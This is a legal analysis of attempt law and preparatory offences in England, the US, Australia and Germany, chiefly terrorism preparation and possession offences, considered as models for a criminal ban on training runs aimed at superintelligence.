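# Preparatory offences as models for banning precursor AI development

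## What is a preparatory offence, and which difficulties in the law of attempt does it answer?

A preparatory offence is a crime that consists of an early step towards some further harm, and the person who takes that step is guilty at once, whether or not the harm follows. Examples include going equipped for theft and trespassing in order to commit a sexual offence. Legislatures create these offences because the law of attempt, the general way of punishing unfinished crimes, applies only at a late stage and requires proof that is often hard to get. Attempt covers nearly every serious crime automatically, whereas a legislature has to write each standalone preparatory offence to cover one kind of step.

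Some lawmakers and campaigners now want to use preparatory offences against superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone has built it. Suppose Parliament has made building superintelligence a crime, and a company is planning a very large training run that might be a step towards the banned system or might only produce another commercial product. The company has the chips and the data, but its engineers have not yet started. A prosecutor who wanted to intervene at this point would look first at the law of attempt.

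A training run is the computation in which a developer uses data to adjust an AI model's internal values until the model performs well. Developers measure its size in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses, and write it as a power of ten. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^25 in a million seconds, a little under twelve days. A company can therefore work out the compute of a planned run fairly closely beforehand, but it cannot do the same for the finished model's abilities. The "specified parameters" of a training offence are the measurable limits that a statute would place on the run, not the model's internal values, which engineers also call "parameters".

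### How late an attempt can begin

Section 1 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* sets the test for attempt in England and Wales. A person is guilty of attempt if, intending to commit an offence, they do an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to it. With a few exceptions, the section applies to offences serious enough to go before a jury. If the trial judge rules that the conduct could amount to an attempt in law, the jury decides whether it did.

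Parliament left it to the courts to decide where preparation ends and attempt begins. In *Gullefer*, an early leading case, a man climbed the fence at a greyhound track and waved at the dogs, hoping that the stewards would declare "no race" and that he would get his stake back from the bookmaker. Lord Lane held that an attempt starts when the defendant "embarks on the crime proper", and that this man had not yet begun to steal anything. Mr Justice Nicol relied on that phrase in *Mason v DPP* (2009). Mason had been drinking and was opening the door of his Land Rover to drive home when a robber with a knife took the keys. He told the police that he had meant to drive drunk. The High Court quashed his conviction for attempting to drive over the limit because opening the door was not part of putting the car in motion, though turning on the engine would have been enough.

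*R v Campbell* (1991), which the same judgment recounts, is the starker case. Police had seen Tony Campbell lurking near a sub post office in a crash helmet and sunglasses. He left, came back a short while later, and was within a yard of the post office when officers arrested him with an imitation gun and a threatening note for the cashier. He admitted that he had intended to rob it, but the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery. Lord Justice Watkins reasoned that Campbell still had to enter, go to the counter and make some hostile act, and that a person who "has not even gained the place" where he could commit the offence will hardly ever have attempted it.

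Gary Geddes was trespassing in a school lavatory with a large knife, lengths of rope and a roll of masking tape, and the prosecution argued that he was lying in wait for a boy. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in June 1996. According to the LCCSA's *R v Gary William Geddes* (1996), a solicitors' association's digest of the appeal, the contents of his rucksack and his presence at the school were insufficient evidence for the charge. The Law Commission's *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009), a report by the statutory body that reviews English law, gives the court's reasoning that Geddes had "only got [himself] ready" and had not "actually tried".

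The Law Commission thought this wrong. It gave the example of a man who creeps up behind someone he means to strangle and takes his hands out of his pockets, only for a police officer to seize them just before he strikes. On the *Geddes* approach, he has not attempted murder. Under other Court of Appeal decisions, however, a man can be guilty of attempted rape when he has done no more than try to subdue his victim. The commissioners ultimately treated *Geddes* as an aberration. They added that the courts may, consciously or not, be drawing the line earlier when the intended harm is graver. If so, there would be more room to prosecute a would-be builder of superintelligence than *Campbell* suggests. But the commissioners offered this only as a possible reading of the cases, and it gives companies and regulators little to plan by.

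American law can treat conduct at an earlier stage as an attempt. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for legislatures whose text the institute adopted in 1962, counts as an attempt any "substantial step" in a course of conduct that the person plans to end in the crime. The step must be "strongly corroborative" of the criminal purpose. Section 5.01, reproduced in Open Casebook's *MPC 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, lists conduct that a court may not rule legally insufficient if it meets that condition. The list includes lying in wait, reconnoitring the place, entering a building unlawfully, and having materials near the scene that serve no lawful purpose there. The facts of *Campbell* and *Geddes* match it almost item by item. vLex's *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, a treatise section, describes the change as a shift in focus from what remains to be done to what the person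 has already done. In *Campbell*, Watkins had focused on the acts that "remained undone".

### Five difficulties

A prosecutor of the training company would face at least five problems, and drawing the line earlier helps with one of them. The rest of the report uses the numbering below.

1. When preparation becomes attempt. The English line comes late and is hard to place in advance, while the American one depends on how plainly an act betrays a criminal purpose. Raising money, buying chips and collecting data are ordinary business, and chips have any number of lawful uses. On the reasoning in *Mason*, starting the run might be like turning on the engine. Even that is open to argument: if superintelligence would take several runs, each larger than the last, a court could treat a finished run as preparation for the next.

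2. Proof of intent to commit the final crime. Purpose is enough, and an English jury may also infer intention where the defendant foresaw a result as virtually certain; the Law Commission's example is someone who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die. A developer who puts the chance of superintelligence at one in ten has foreseen a risk, and taking a foreseen risk without justification is recklessness, a lesser fault. The evidence may also fit a smaller wrong or none. In *Ferriter, Regina v* (2012) the Court of Appeal found too little to show that a man intended rape and not a lesser sexual assault, and a company's papers might likewise show only that it wanted a better model than its rivals had.

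3. A final crime not yet specific enough to charge. Attempt, conspiracy and incitement all attach to a particular offence, as Ireland's Law Reform Commission's *Consultation Paper on Inchoate Offences* (2008) explains, so the prosecutor has to name one. At the planning stage the company may not have settled what system it is building, and whether that system would meet the legal definition of superintelligence may be anyone's guess. If the ban carried only civil penalties, there would be no offence to attempt at all.

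4. The claim that the crime was impossible. Section 1(2) of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* disposes of this in law, since a person can attempt what the facts make impossible, and section 1(3) judges intention on the facts as the person believed them to be. A developer could not escape by proving that its method would never have worked. The claim comes back as a denial of intent, though: engineers who sincerely thought that the method could not produce superintelligence were not trying to produce it.

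5. The effect of stopping voluntarily. Section 1 contains no defence of abandonment, so in England a change of heart after the line does not undo the attempt, while before the line there is nothing to undo. The Model Penal Code does allow the defence, if the person gives up completely and voluntarily. A developer that halted a run because its own tests alarmed it might qualify. One that halted because inspectors were on their way, or in order to resume at a better moment, would not.

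The difficulties overlap. Better evidence on difficulty 2 can ease difficulty 1, as the New Zealand courts recognised in *Johnston v R*, summarised in an Oxford University Press (2018) update to a criminal law textbook. The court said that clear intent does not turn preparation into an attempt, but that a judge who knows the plan can classify an act with more certainty. Minutes in which directors resolved to build superintelligence would help a prosecutor in the same way. A court that settles difficulty 1 may also not need to decide difficulty 5. According to LawTeacher's *R v Campbell* (2019), a student case summary and so a fairly weak source, Campbell claimed that he had changed his mind about the robbery before his arrest. Watkins's remark that the acts were preparation "even if he was still of a mind to rob" suggests that the court did not need to decide whether his claim was true.

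Conspiracy, the other obvious charge, would avoid difficulty 1, because the crime is the agreement itself and nobody has to come close to carrying it out. It does little to resolve the other difficulties. The Criminal Law Act 1977 requires an agreement on a course of conduct that will "necessarily amount to or involve" an offence if the parties carry it out as they intend. Directors who agree to train a model that might prove superintelligent do not seem to have made such an agreement.

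### The general offence that the Law Commission proposed and dropped

One response to difficulty 1 would be to rewrite the general law. In an October 2007 consultation paper, the Law Commission proposed replacing section 1(1) of the 1981 Act with two offences carrying the same maximum penalty. "Attempt" would cover only the last acts needed to commit the crime, and a new offence of "criminal preparation" would cover the immediately preceding acts that form part of carrying out the plan. A list of examples would guide the courts on what counted as criminal preparation. The Commission thought judges had reached decisions like *Geddes* because they took the word "attempt" in its everyday sense of trying.

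The name suggests a much wider offence than the one proposed. Together, the two offences would have covered only what the commissioners thought Parliament had meant section 1(1) to cover in 1981. Someone who bought a knife, intending to store it and kill with it some days later, would have committed neither offence. The company that had installed its chips but not started its training run would probably have committed neither as well.

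Even so, few respondents to the consultation liked the proposal. The Police Federation and the Association of Chief Police Officers supported it, but the Crown Prosecution Service, the Criminal Bar Association and the Council of Her Majesty's Circuit Judges (2008) opposed it. The Council expected prosecutors to charge both offences as alternatives. Jurors might then all agree that the defendant had at least got as far as criminal preparation but split on whether he had reached the last act, in which case they could not return a verdict on either count and the case might have to be retried. The Council also expected defendants to offer to plead guilty to preparation in the hope of a lighter sentence. The judges regretted the narrow reading of the 1981 Act, but thought the courts could correct it by ordinary interpretation. They did see a place for specific offences, such as going equipped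 for theft.

The 2009 report dropped the scheme after the Law Commission considered eleven objections and found only one sound. That objection was that the courts had read the Act widely more often than narrowly, and that where a narrow reading left a gap, Parliament could fill it with an offence made for the context. Parliament had already done this after *Geddes* with section 63 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which punishes trespass with intent to commit a sexual offence. The Law Commission's project page for *Conspiracy and Attempts* lists the report's other recommendations as accepted but not to be implemented.

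The Law Commission rejected a broader proposal by J Rogers in the *Criminal Law Review*. Rogers wanted a general offence of preparation for anyone with a settled intention to commit a crime who had done something that both contributed to the crime and corroborated the intention. This would have reached far earlier conduct than the 2007 scheme. The Commission replied that it had not set out to reform the law completely, and that the offence would need a meaning of intent found nowhere else in criminal law. It preferred CMV Clarkson's view that lawmakers can test the need for a new offence more easily when it concerns specific acts and a clearly defined harm. Clarkson's point favours an offence written specifically for AI training over extending the law of attempt, but a ban on superintelligence may lack a clearly defined harm.

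### Four forms of standalone offence

*Mason* shows on a small scale what a specific offence can do. Opening the car door was too early a step to count as an attempt to drive. But prosecutors had also charged the defendant with being in charge of a vehicle while over the limit, which requires no driving or attempt to drive, and his own barrister accepted that he had committed that offence. The only reason the High Court could not convict him of it was that the prosecution had offered no evidence on the charge in the magistrates' court, which had dismissed it.

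Standalone preparatory offences take four main forms, which differ in what the prosecutor has to prove.

| Form | What the prosecutor proves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-based preparation | Preparatory conduct of any kind, done with a stated further purpose (an "ulterior intent") | Preparing terrorist acts, section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 |
| Possession and tool | Having a thing, sometimes in suspicious circumstances; or making, adapting or supplying a thing designed for crime or likely to serve it | Going equipped for theft |
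| Fixed-limit | A defined act past a stated line, with no further purpose | Being in charge of a vehicle while over the alcohol limit |
| Breach-of-duty | Failure to take a precaution, or to hold a licence, that the law requires | Using a vehicle without insurance |

Real statutes do not always fit a single row of the table. The trespass offence that followed *Geddes* requires both a defined act and an ulterior intent. It is closest to intent-based preparation, but far narrower than an offence that covers any preparatory conduct. A fixed-limit offence may also include a fault element, if the legislature requires the accused to have known that the act exceeded the limit.

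An intent-based offence removes difficulty 1 but leaves nearly all of difficulty 2, because the prosecutor must still prove the purpose that makes innocent-looking conduct criminal. A fixed-limit offence requires no proof of purpose, so its success depends on whether the legislature has set the limit in the right place. A driver over the alcohol limit, for example, is guilty however steadily he drives. An offence of training an AI system beyond specified parameters would most naturally take this form, and it would also catch a company that had no intention of building superintelligence.

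## How does an offence of preparing terrorist acts work, and what is its record?

Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 is the clearest example in English law of a preparation offence based on intent. Parliament passed the Act after the London bombings of July 2005. A person commits the offence if he intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, and "engages in any conduct in preparation for giving effect to his intention". The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A government that wanted to stop people at an early stage from building superintelligence, but doubted it could choose the right technical limit, could borrow this wording almost unchanged.

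### What the prosecution has to prove

The offence covers "any conduct" in preparation for the intended act. The conduct need not be dangerous, unlawful or unusual, so buying a rail ticket would be enough if it was part of the preparation. A person who reads extremist magazines, or who hopes that somebody will blow up Parliament, has not committed this offence unless he has also started preparing to act.

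The defendant must intend to commit or assist terrorism as defined in the Terrorism Act 2000. Jonathan Hall KC, the barrister who reviews terrorism law for the government, divides that definition into three parts in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (2025). First, someone must use or threaten serious action, such as violence, major damage to property or serious interference with an electronic system. Second, the action must aim to influence a government or an international organisation, or to intimidate the public, although prosecutors do not have to prove this part where the attacker uses guns or explosives. Third, its purpose must be to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. It does not matter which cause. *Preparation of Terrorist Acts, Section 5 Terrorism Act 2006* (Lowe, 2021), an article by a former police officer,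 cites the Court of Appeal's 2016 ruling in *C and R* that Parliament had legislated against terrorism of every kind.

The section 5 offence requires both the intent and the preparatory conduct. Lowe writes at one point that it requires the intent "or" the conduct, which is an important slip. A man who has resolved to attack a crowd but done nothing about it is innocent under section 5, and so is a man who buys fertiliser for his garden.

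Under section 5(2), the prosecution does not have to prove, as it normally would, that the defendant had a particular act in mind. The intention and the preparations can relate to one particular act, to a type of act, or to terrorism generally. A defendant who intended to kill people for a cause, and was collecting equipment while still deciding where to attack, is guilty.

The explanatory notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006* (2006) give the government's reasons for section 5. The law of attempt applied too late, conspiracy could not reach a person working alone, and neither covered a general intention to carry out terrorism with no specific offence in view. The notes give the example of a person who has the necessary intention and items that could be used for terrorism, though not immediately. Section 5 therefore addressed difficulties 1 and 3, but not difficulty 2, proof of intent.

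### How little conduct is enough

Muhammad Billal, a teenager from Nelson in Lancashire, pleaded guilty to two section 5 offences and four offences of collecting information useful to terrorists. Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb sentenced him at the Central Criminal Court on 2 July 2026. There had been no trial, so she set out the facts at length, and her remarks in *Rex v Muhammad Billal* show clearly what a modern section 5 case consists of.

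His first offence was preparing an attack in Britain between February and October 2024, and he did nearly all of it on a phone. He looked up how to buy a gun, browsed hunting knives and chest rigs for ammunition, and searched for shooting ranges, military bases, schools, synagogues, railway stations and a football ground. His most concrete step was paying £660 in Bitcoin towards a gun he found through a Telegram marketplace, with another £600 due in cash on delivery. He told an online contact that he was "not hundred percent sure" the gun was real. It never arrived, and he later cancelled the order and got some of his money back. He had not chosen a target because he was waiting for the weapon.

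Billal had no weapon and no chosen victim, so nobody could plausibly have charged him with attempted murder. The Court of Appeal quashed Tony Campbell's conviction for attempted robbery, even though Campbell had come much closer to committing his crime than Billal had.

The second offence was preparing to join Islamic State in Somalia. Billal shaved off his beard, bought equipment, obtained an Ethiopian visa, booked flights from Manchester to Addis Ababa via Dubai, and reserved a hotel. Officers intercepted him at the airport on 20 November 2024. Any tourist might have done all of this, and he told police he was going to Ethiopia for the sunshine.

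The case also bears on difficulties 4 and 5, impossibility and voluntary stopping. His barrister pointed out that the recruiter who called himself "Hablos" might have had no connection with Islamic State, and that there might have been no camp for Billal to reach. The judge accepted that doubts about the gun were relevant to how serious the domestic plan was, but they were no defence to the charge. Giving up the domestic plan did not undo the first offence, which was complete as soon as he had done a preparatory act with the necessary intention. The judge found in any case that he had not given up terrorism and had only "changed route".

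### How prosecutors prove the intention

Because Billal's conduct was so ordinary, the case depended on why he did it, and he had left a great deal of evidence of that. He had defended Islamic State in a Discord conversation, recorded an audio message proclaiming support for it, and told Hablos that he was ready to travel. He had tried to conceal his activity by using encrypted apps, false names and a new SIM card, and by following advice to remove anything Islamic from his phone and fill it with music and footballers. After his arrest, officers searching his cell found a drawing of the Islamic State flag. He accepted, in an interview for the pre-sentence report, that he had intended to kill members of the public in the hope that the police would shoot him. Because this admission came after his plea, it played no part in proving the charge.

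The purchases and searches also corroborated each other. A search for chest rigs proves little by itself, but it is stronger evidence alongside a payment for a gun and repeated reading of an article on knife attacks. Lowe advises investigators to look for such patterns, while remembering that freedom of expression protects a good deal of extremist material.

Hall is more cautious about what such material can prove. He calls the step from what people read to what they intend "something of an inferential jump", since someone fascinated by famous terrorists may be interested in the gore rather than the cause. The inference is safer if the person has shared the material or added comments that show they have absorbed it. Elsewhere in the review, he warns that online rhetoric rarely reflects offline intentions, and that many young people make dreadful boasts about violence but only a tiny fraction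 act on them.

Contested section 5 trials have ended in both conviction and acquittal. In August 2014 police stopped Brusthom Ziamani, who was 19, in an east London street with a knife and a hammer in his rucksack. The bag was similar to the one Gary Geddes had carried into the school, and Ziamani was further from any victim than Geddes had been. But he had written a letter about waging war and told a former girlfriend of his plans, and a jury convicted him. In Erol Incedal's car, police found the address of a house that Tony Blair owned. They also found a bomb-making document on a memory card. Prosecutors alleged that he was preparing an attack, either on a prominent person or an indiscriminate one. One jury convicted him of having the document but could not agree on the section 5 charge, and a second jury acquitted him of that charge in March 2015. The court heard much of the evidence in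 secret, so it is hard to know what persuaded the second jury. Section 5(2) allowed prosecutors to leave the target open, but they still had to make the jury sure of his intention.

Most of the well-documented cases never reached that test. Lowe describes two others at length. Safiyya Shaikh, an Islamic State supporter, stayed at a hotel near St Paul's Cathedral, filmed the cathedral's layout and security, and told undercover officers that she meant to plant a bomb under the dome. Jack Renshaw, a neo-Nazi, bought a machete to kill the MP Rosie Cooper and bragged about the plan to other members of his group. Both pleaded guilty, as Billal did. These cases show that section 5 works well when the accused has told somebody, often an undercover officer or a recruiter, exactly what they want to do. They are much weaker evidence of how accurately police and juries would judge a suspect who confides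 in nobody and keeps no notes, because such people seldom appear in the record.

### Sentencing by distance from the attack

The offence covers everything from the first purchase to the eve of the attack, and the courts distinguish between degrees of seriousness at sentencing. In *R v Kahar* (2016), the Court of Appeal graded section 5 offending into six levels, from steps not far short of attempted mass murder down to the most minor preparation. According to Lowe's summary, the court considered whether the defendant intended the violence to happen in Britain or abroad, how complex and lengthy the planning was, how committed he was, and whether he had tried to indoctrinate other people.

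The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges in England and Wales, replaced the six levels with a grid in 2018. The grid combines culpability, judged mostly by the offender's role and how far preparation had gone, with the harm risked. Cheema-Grubb put the Somalia offence in culpability category B, which includes people with a significant role whose preparations were so nearly complete that the activity would very likely have gone ahead if nobody had stopped them. Because the offence risked multiple deaths, the starting point was custody for life with a minimum term of 15 years. She put the attack planned in Britain one category lower, with a starting point of 15 years' custody, because Billal had got as far as trying to buy a gun but had dropped the plan before he was caught.

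| | Preparing an attack in Britain | Preparing to join Islamic State in Somalia |
|---|---|---|
| How far it had gone | Targets researched, gun ordered, order cancelled | Visa and flights obtained, intercepted at the airport |
| Guideline starting point | 15 years' custody | Life, with a minimum of 15 years |
| Sentence | 6 years | 13½ years, plus 5 years' extended licence |

The sentences are lower than the starting points mainly because of his age, his autism and anxiety, and his guilty plea. They run at the same time, and the longer one reflects all his offending, so the gap between them overstates the effect of distance.

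How close the defendant had come to committing the offence decided guilt in *Campbell* and *Geddes*, but it therefore now affects the length of the sentence instead. This lets a judge place a case on a scale, whereas a jury trying an attempt can only convict or acquit. It also means that stopping early can earn a reduction, even though it is no defence. The defence in *Billal* relied on the guideline, under which a larger reduction may be right where an offender voluntarily desisted at an early stage. But how close an offender gets may be outside his control, and the courts do not treat good police work as mitigation. In *R v Boular* (2019), which Cheema-Grubb cited, the Court of Appeal held that culpability depends on what the offender was planning and how close and determined he was, and that it makes no difference if the police would have prevented the attack.

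A drawback is that the offence leaves it almost entirely to a single judge to separate serious plotters from hapless ones at sentencing, where the maximum is life. That gives little help to someone deciding what they may lawfully do.

### What the figures can and cannot show

The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026) gives official figures on the use of these powers and has a chapter on terrorism arrests and their outcomes. Overall arrest totals for 2025 are a poor guide to section 5, because police that year arrested large numbers of people for showing support for Palestine Action, a protest group that ministers had banned in July. The Home Office also classes each person charged by a principal offence, so Billal, who faced six counts, would be counted once.

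Charges and convictions for preparation are a better measure, but they reflect how often the police find such cases and how well prosecutors choose them. A high conviction rate may mean that the offence is well drafted, or that the Crown Prosecution Service brings only cases with a confession or an undercover officer. The rate also leaves out people whom the police arrested and released, which matters to anyone worried about mistakes.

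None of these counts measures attacks prevented. Hall quotes the head of MI5, the domestic security service, who said in October 2024 that MI5 and the police had disrupted 43 late-stage plots since March 2017. The figure is the agencies' own and covers disruption by every means they have, including charges unrelated to terrorism and civil orders that restrict a person's movements. Without section 5, prosecutors might still have charged some late-stage plots as conspiracy, or even as attempt. To credit the offence with preventing an attack, one would need to know that the attack would have happened and that no other power would have stopped it.

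Billal's case shows how difficult that is even with a full confession. He had cancelled the gun before he was stopped, the gun may have been a fraud, and nobody could fill the gaps in his route to the camp. But he told the probation officer that he would have killed innocent people in Somalia, and that he was glad the police had prevented him from "becoming a murderer". Most people would count that as a success for section 5, and it probably was one, but it doesn't tell us how many lives were saved.

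### Australia and Germany

Australia's equivalent, section 101.6 of the federal Criminal Code, punishes any act done in preparation for, or planning, a terrorist act. The maximum sentence is also life imprisonment, and a person can be guilty even if no terrorist act occurs or the preparation was not for a specific one.

Faheem Khalid Lodhi, a Sydney architect, was among the first people to face the charge. Prosecutors alleged under section 101.6 that in October 2003 he had sought information about the availability of materials that could be used to make explosives. He had also obtained maps of the electricity grid and had handwritten notes on making bombs and poisons, for which he faced separate charges. Before the trial, his lawyers objected that the indictment was defective, partly because it did not specify what he was allegedly preparing. The New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal rejected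 the objection in 2006. Chief Justice Spigelman held that Parliament had clearly meant to create offences for cases where the offender has not yet decided precisely what he intends to do, and that it had chosen to impose liability well before the point where people could be charged with conspiracy. A jury convicted Lodhi, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years.

This goes about as far as a preparatory offence can. It is awkward to apply when a defendant has decided little, because there is less for his acts to be preparation for, and the court must rely more on his general outlook to explain them. Australian prosecutors have reached even earlier conduct by charging groups with conspiracy to do acts in preparation for a terrorist act, which makes the crime an agreement to start preparing.

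German law is narrower. Section 89a of the Criminal Code, which dates from 2009, applies to preparing a serious violent offence that endangers the state, essentially murder, manslaughter or hostage-taking intended to undermine a state or its constitution. It covers only specified forms of preparation. In the version that the Federal Court of Justice considered in 2014, these included training in the use of weapons or explosives, making or procuring them, storing essential components, and collecting substantial funds. The maximum sentence is ten years, and a court may reduce the sentence or impose none if the offender voluntarily gives up the preparation and averts or substantially reduces the danger.

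In a case about home-made explosives, the defence argued that Germany's offence was unconstitutional because it punished people too long before any harm. The court upheld the offence but interpreted it narrowly. Because some of the listed acts are outwardly innocent and far removed from any attack, it held that the accused must already be firmly resolved to carry out the violent offence when he prepares for it. German criminal law normally requires only that a person recognise that a result is possible and accept it. The court held that this weaker intent was not enough as to whether the attack would take place, although details such as the time and the victim could remain open.

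| | United Kingdom, section 5 | Australia, section 101.6 | Germany, section 89a (as of 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Any conduct in preparation | Any act of preparation or planning | Listed acts only |
| How settled the plan must be | Intention to commit or assist terrorism, but no particular act | No specific act, and the accused may not have decided what to do | Firm resolve to commit a serious violent offence, with details open |
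| Maximum | Life | Life | Ten years |

*Lodhi* and the German ruling answer different questions, though they can look like opposites. Spigelman was dealing with a plan that had a vague object, while the German judges were dealing with a person who had only a vague commitment to act. Someone may be fully resolved to attack but undecided about where, or have a detailed plan that he will probably never carry out. Section 5(2) expressly settles the issue of a vague object, but leaves the jury to decide whether a wavering planner has the required "intention".

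### Planning a mass killing without a cause

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport. Prosecutors found no evidence that he was advancing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so the attack was not terrorism in law. The government asked Hall whether the law should change. His review of March 2025 advised against widening the definition of terrorism, a change that would have exposed football hooligans and people who swap violent war footage to terrorism powers. But he found a gap in the law on people who plan attacks alone. If police found a man's careful handwritten plans for a massacre, which he had shown to no one, they could not charge him with planning it unless he had a terrorist purpose.

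The gap exists only for people acting alone. Hall's examples include two teenagers from Northallerton who idolised the Columbine killers, drew up a list of targets at their school and stored screws and flammable liquid in a hideout. Because there were two of them, they could be charged with conspiracy, and a jury convicted them in 2018. Someone acting alone will often have committed some other offence. Kyle Davies, who had drawn 77 stick figures to represent the victims of the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, tried to buy a pistol on the dark web. A jury convicted him of firearms offences despite his claim that the massacre was only a "vague idea". That leaves lone planners who have no terrorist cause, no illegal weapon and no terrorist manual. They are a small group, but they include anyone who intends to use a kitchen knife, and Hall concluded that the gap was "real and not theoretical".

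Hall recommended a new offence for anyone who, intending to kill two or more people, engages in any conduct in preparation for doing so, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It is the same as the section 5 offence except for the intention required. He warned that offences of this sort give major power to the authorities, because they depend on police, prosecutors and juries fairly assessing a person's behaviour and "not making terrible mistakes about a person's true intentions". He thought that having to prove terrorism, and not just intended violence, was some safeguard against overbroad liability. His proposal replaces that safeguard with a high threshold of intended harm.

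How much this matters depends on how many people look dangerous but are not. In the year to March 2024, Prevent, the official programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, received 162 referrals about school massacres, and Hall reports that it took on 19 of them as cases. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that a year later 469 referrals concerned a fascination with extreme violence or mass casualty attacks, with the quarterly figure rising from 82 to 279. The rise came in the quarter when Rudakubana was sentenced, so it may reflect teachers' fear as much as any change in teenagers. Either way, the police would be looking for a handful of real planners among hundreds of worrying young people, and the offence would require them to tell the two groups apart by intention.

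It is also doubtful that the missing offence was why the Southport attack was not prevented. The Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026) lists five fundamental failings identified by the inquiry's chair, Sir Adrian Fulford: no agency took ownership of the risk, agencies shared information badly, they excused the attacker's behaviour as autism, nobody intervened in his online life, and his parents did not act. None of these is a gap in the criminal law. An extra charge helps only if somebody is investigating, although a clear police power might have given some agency a stronger reason to take on the case.

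Ministers still accepted Hall's argument. BBC News' *New criminal offence to target violence obsessed suspects earlier* (2025) reported the plan in July 2025, when Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, promised to treat such plotting as seriously as terrorism. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 then announced a National Security Bill that would, among other things, criminalise planning a mass casualty attack. The briefing promised "appropriate safeguards" so that the offence would catch only people who pose a genuine risk to the public, but it did not describe the safeguards or specify how many intended deaths would make an attack a mass casualty one.

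The UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026) has a very similar name to the promised bill, but it deals with bodies that carry out hostile activity for foreign powers and does not contain the planning offence. It was introduced in June and is now law, and MI5 (2026) welcomed its Royal Assent on 8 July. The Home Office's July response lists legislation against planning mass casualty attacks among changes the government "has delivered", but the home secretary writes in its foreword that "we will legislate". The foreword is the better guide, so the offence was still a commitment in July 2026. Ghazi (2026) notes in *What is Before Parliament?* that the new Burnham government first faced Parliament in September, and that bills generally fall if they have not completed their stages when a session ends. The present session began in May 2026 and sessions usually last about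 a year, so a bill to create the offence would normally have to pass by about spring 2027 or be carried over.

### Intention carries the case

If a drafter replaced the killing of two or more people in Hall's wording with the building of superintelligence, the ordinary business of any AI company would count as "any conduct in preparation". A prosecution would then depend entirely on what the directors intended.

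Terrorism cases can rely on proof of purpose because the defendant's purpose tends to show. A teenager has no good reason to compare AK-47 magazines with the timetable of a local school, and if he also pledges allegiance to Islamic State, there is little doubt about what he intends. An order for ten thousand chips, however, has an obvious commercial explanation. A prosecutor would have a case if the company's founder had said publicly that he was going to build superintelligence and the jury believed him, but would have no case against a rival with a more discreet founder, even if the two training runs were identical. The law would therefore punish candour, and within a year or so every company would have learned not to write such things down. Requiring firm resolve, on the German model, would protect a developer who merely thinks superintelligence possible, but it would make cases depend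 even more on evidence of what the developer wanted.

The German list of acts suggests how prosecutors could rely less on diaries and messages to prove purpose than under an offence covering "any conduct". If a statute names a few kinds of conduct that seldom have an innocent explanation, the act itself becomes evidence of the purpose. A legislature can more safely relax the intent requirement when the list is narrower and the listed acts are stronger evidence of purpose.

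## What do possession and tool offences add, including the new ones aimed at AI models?

A possession offence goes further than Germany's list of acts, because the prosecutor starts from an object and does not have to show that its owner had begun preparing anything. Erol Incedal's first jury, for example, convicted him of having a bomb-making document, and the prosecution did not have to prove what he meant to do with it. Neither that jury nor his second convicted him of preparing an attack.

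If there is no plan to prove, the prosecutor needs another way to distinguish a criminal from someone who happens to own a timer or a bag of fertiliser. The distinction may rest on the suspicious circumstances in which the person has the item, or on the nature of the item itself. The Terrorism Act 2000 contains one offence of each kind. Tool offences, which also cover making and supplying tools, raise the same problem with software that honest people use every day.

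### Suspicious articles and useful information

Section 57 of the Act makes it an offence to possess an article "in circumstances which give rise to a reasonable suspicion" that the person has it for a purpose connected with terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Almost anything can be an article. Lee's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Criminalising Pre-Inchoate Terrorism-Related Offences*, quotes a list of typical items that includes batteries, rubber gloves, scales and gas cylinders. The offence began in Northern Ireland. Lord Lloyd, who reviewed terrorism law in 1996, defended it, arguing that terrorists usually make their own bombs, so police may find timers and chemicals in highly incriminating circumstances without finding any explosive.

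The phrase "for a purpose connected with" could be read very broadly, but the Court of Appeal limited it in *R v Zafar* (2008). The defendants had extremist propaganda on their computers, and prosecutors said that they planned to train in Pakistan and then fight in Afghanistan. Lord Phillips held that the circumstances must raise a suspicion that the defendant intends the article itself to be used for terrorism. A connection between the material and the journey to Pakistan was not enough, and the court quashed the convictions. Even so, as Lee points out, the prosecution only has to prove grounds for suspecting the intention, not the intention itself.

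An earlier case, *Rowe v R* (2007), dealt with mixed motives. Rowe had a notebook explaining how to operate a mortar, and he argued that he had it to protect Muslims from attack. The Court of Appeal held that he would still be guilty if he also had it for a separate, terrorist purpose. A similar rule would help prosecutors if an AI company's directors wanted both a better product and, eventually, superintelligence.

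Section 58 covers anyone who collects, records or possesses information "of a kind likely to be useful to" a person committing or preparing terrorism, even without suspicious circumstances. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum is again 15 years. In *R v K* (2008) the Court of Appeal held that the information must offer practical assistance and call for an explanation.

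The House of Lords considered both sections in *R v G and R v J* (2009). It held that a document falls within section 58 only if its information is useful to terrorists by its nature. Prosecutors may call evidence to explain a chemical formula or break a code, but they cannot bring an ordinary timetable within the section by using other evidence about its owner. Lee takes the decision to mean that a map of the London Underground might fall within section 58 in suspicious circumstances, but the passage she quotes from the judgment suggests it would not. Section 57 is the appropriate charge for someone who has a map for a terrorist purpose.

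The accused must know what sort of information he has but need not have a terrorist aim. Courts have sometimes interpreted "useful" broadly. In *Amjad v R* (2016), the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction where the material included a list of fitness requirements for a mujahideen fighter. Lee finds it hard to see how a set of exercises could bring an attack much closer.

Parliament also had trouble deciding how much viewing should be criminal. The 2018 bill originally required three viewings, to show a pattern of behaviour. Max Hill, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, asked why someone could be innocently curious twice but not a third time. Ministers responded by reducing the number to one, partly because three viewings would have been awkward to prove, and so made the offence simpler and much harsher.

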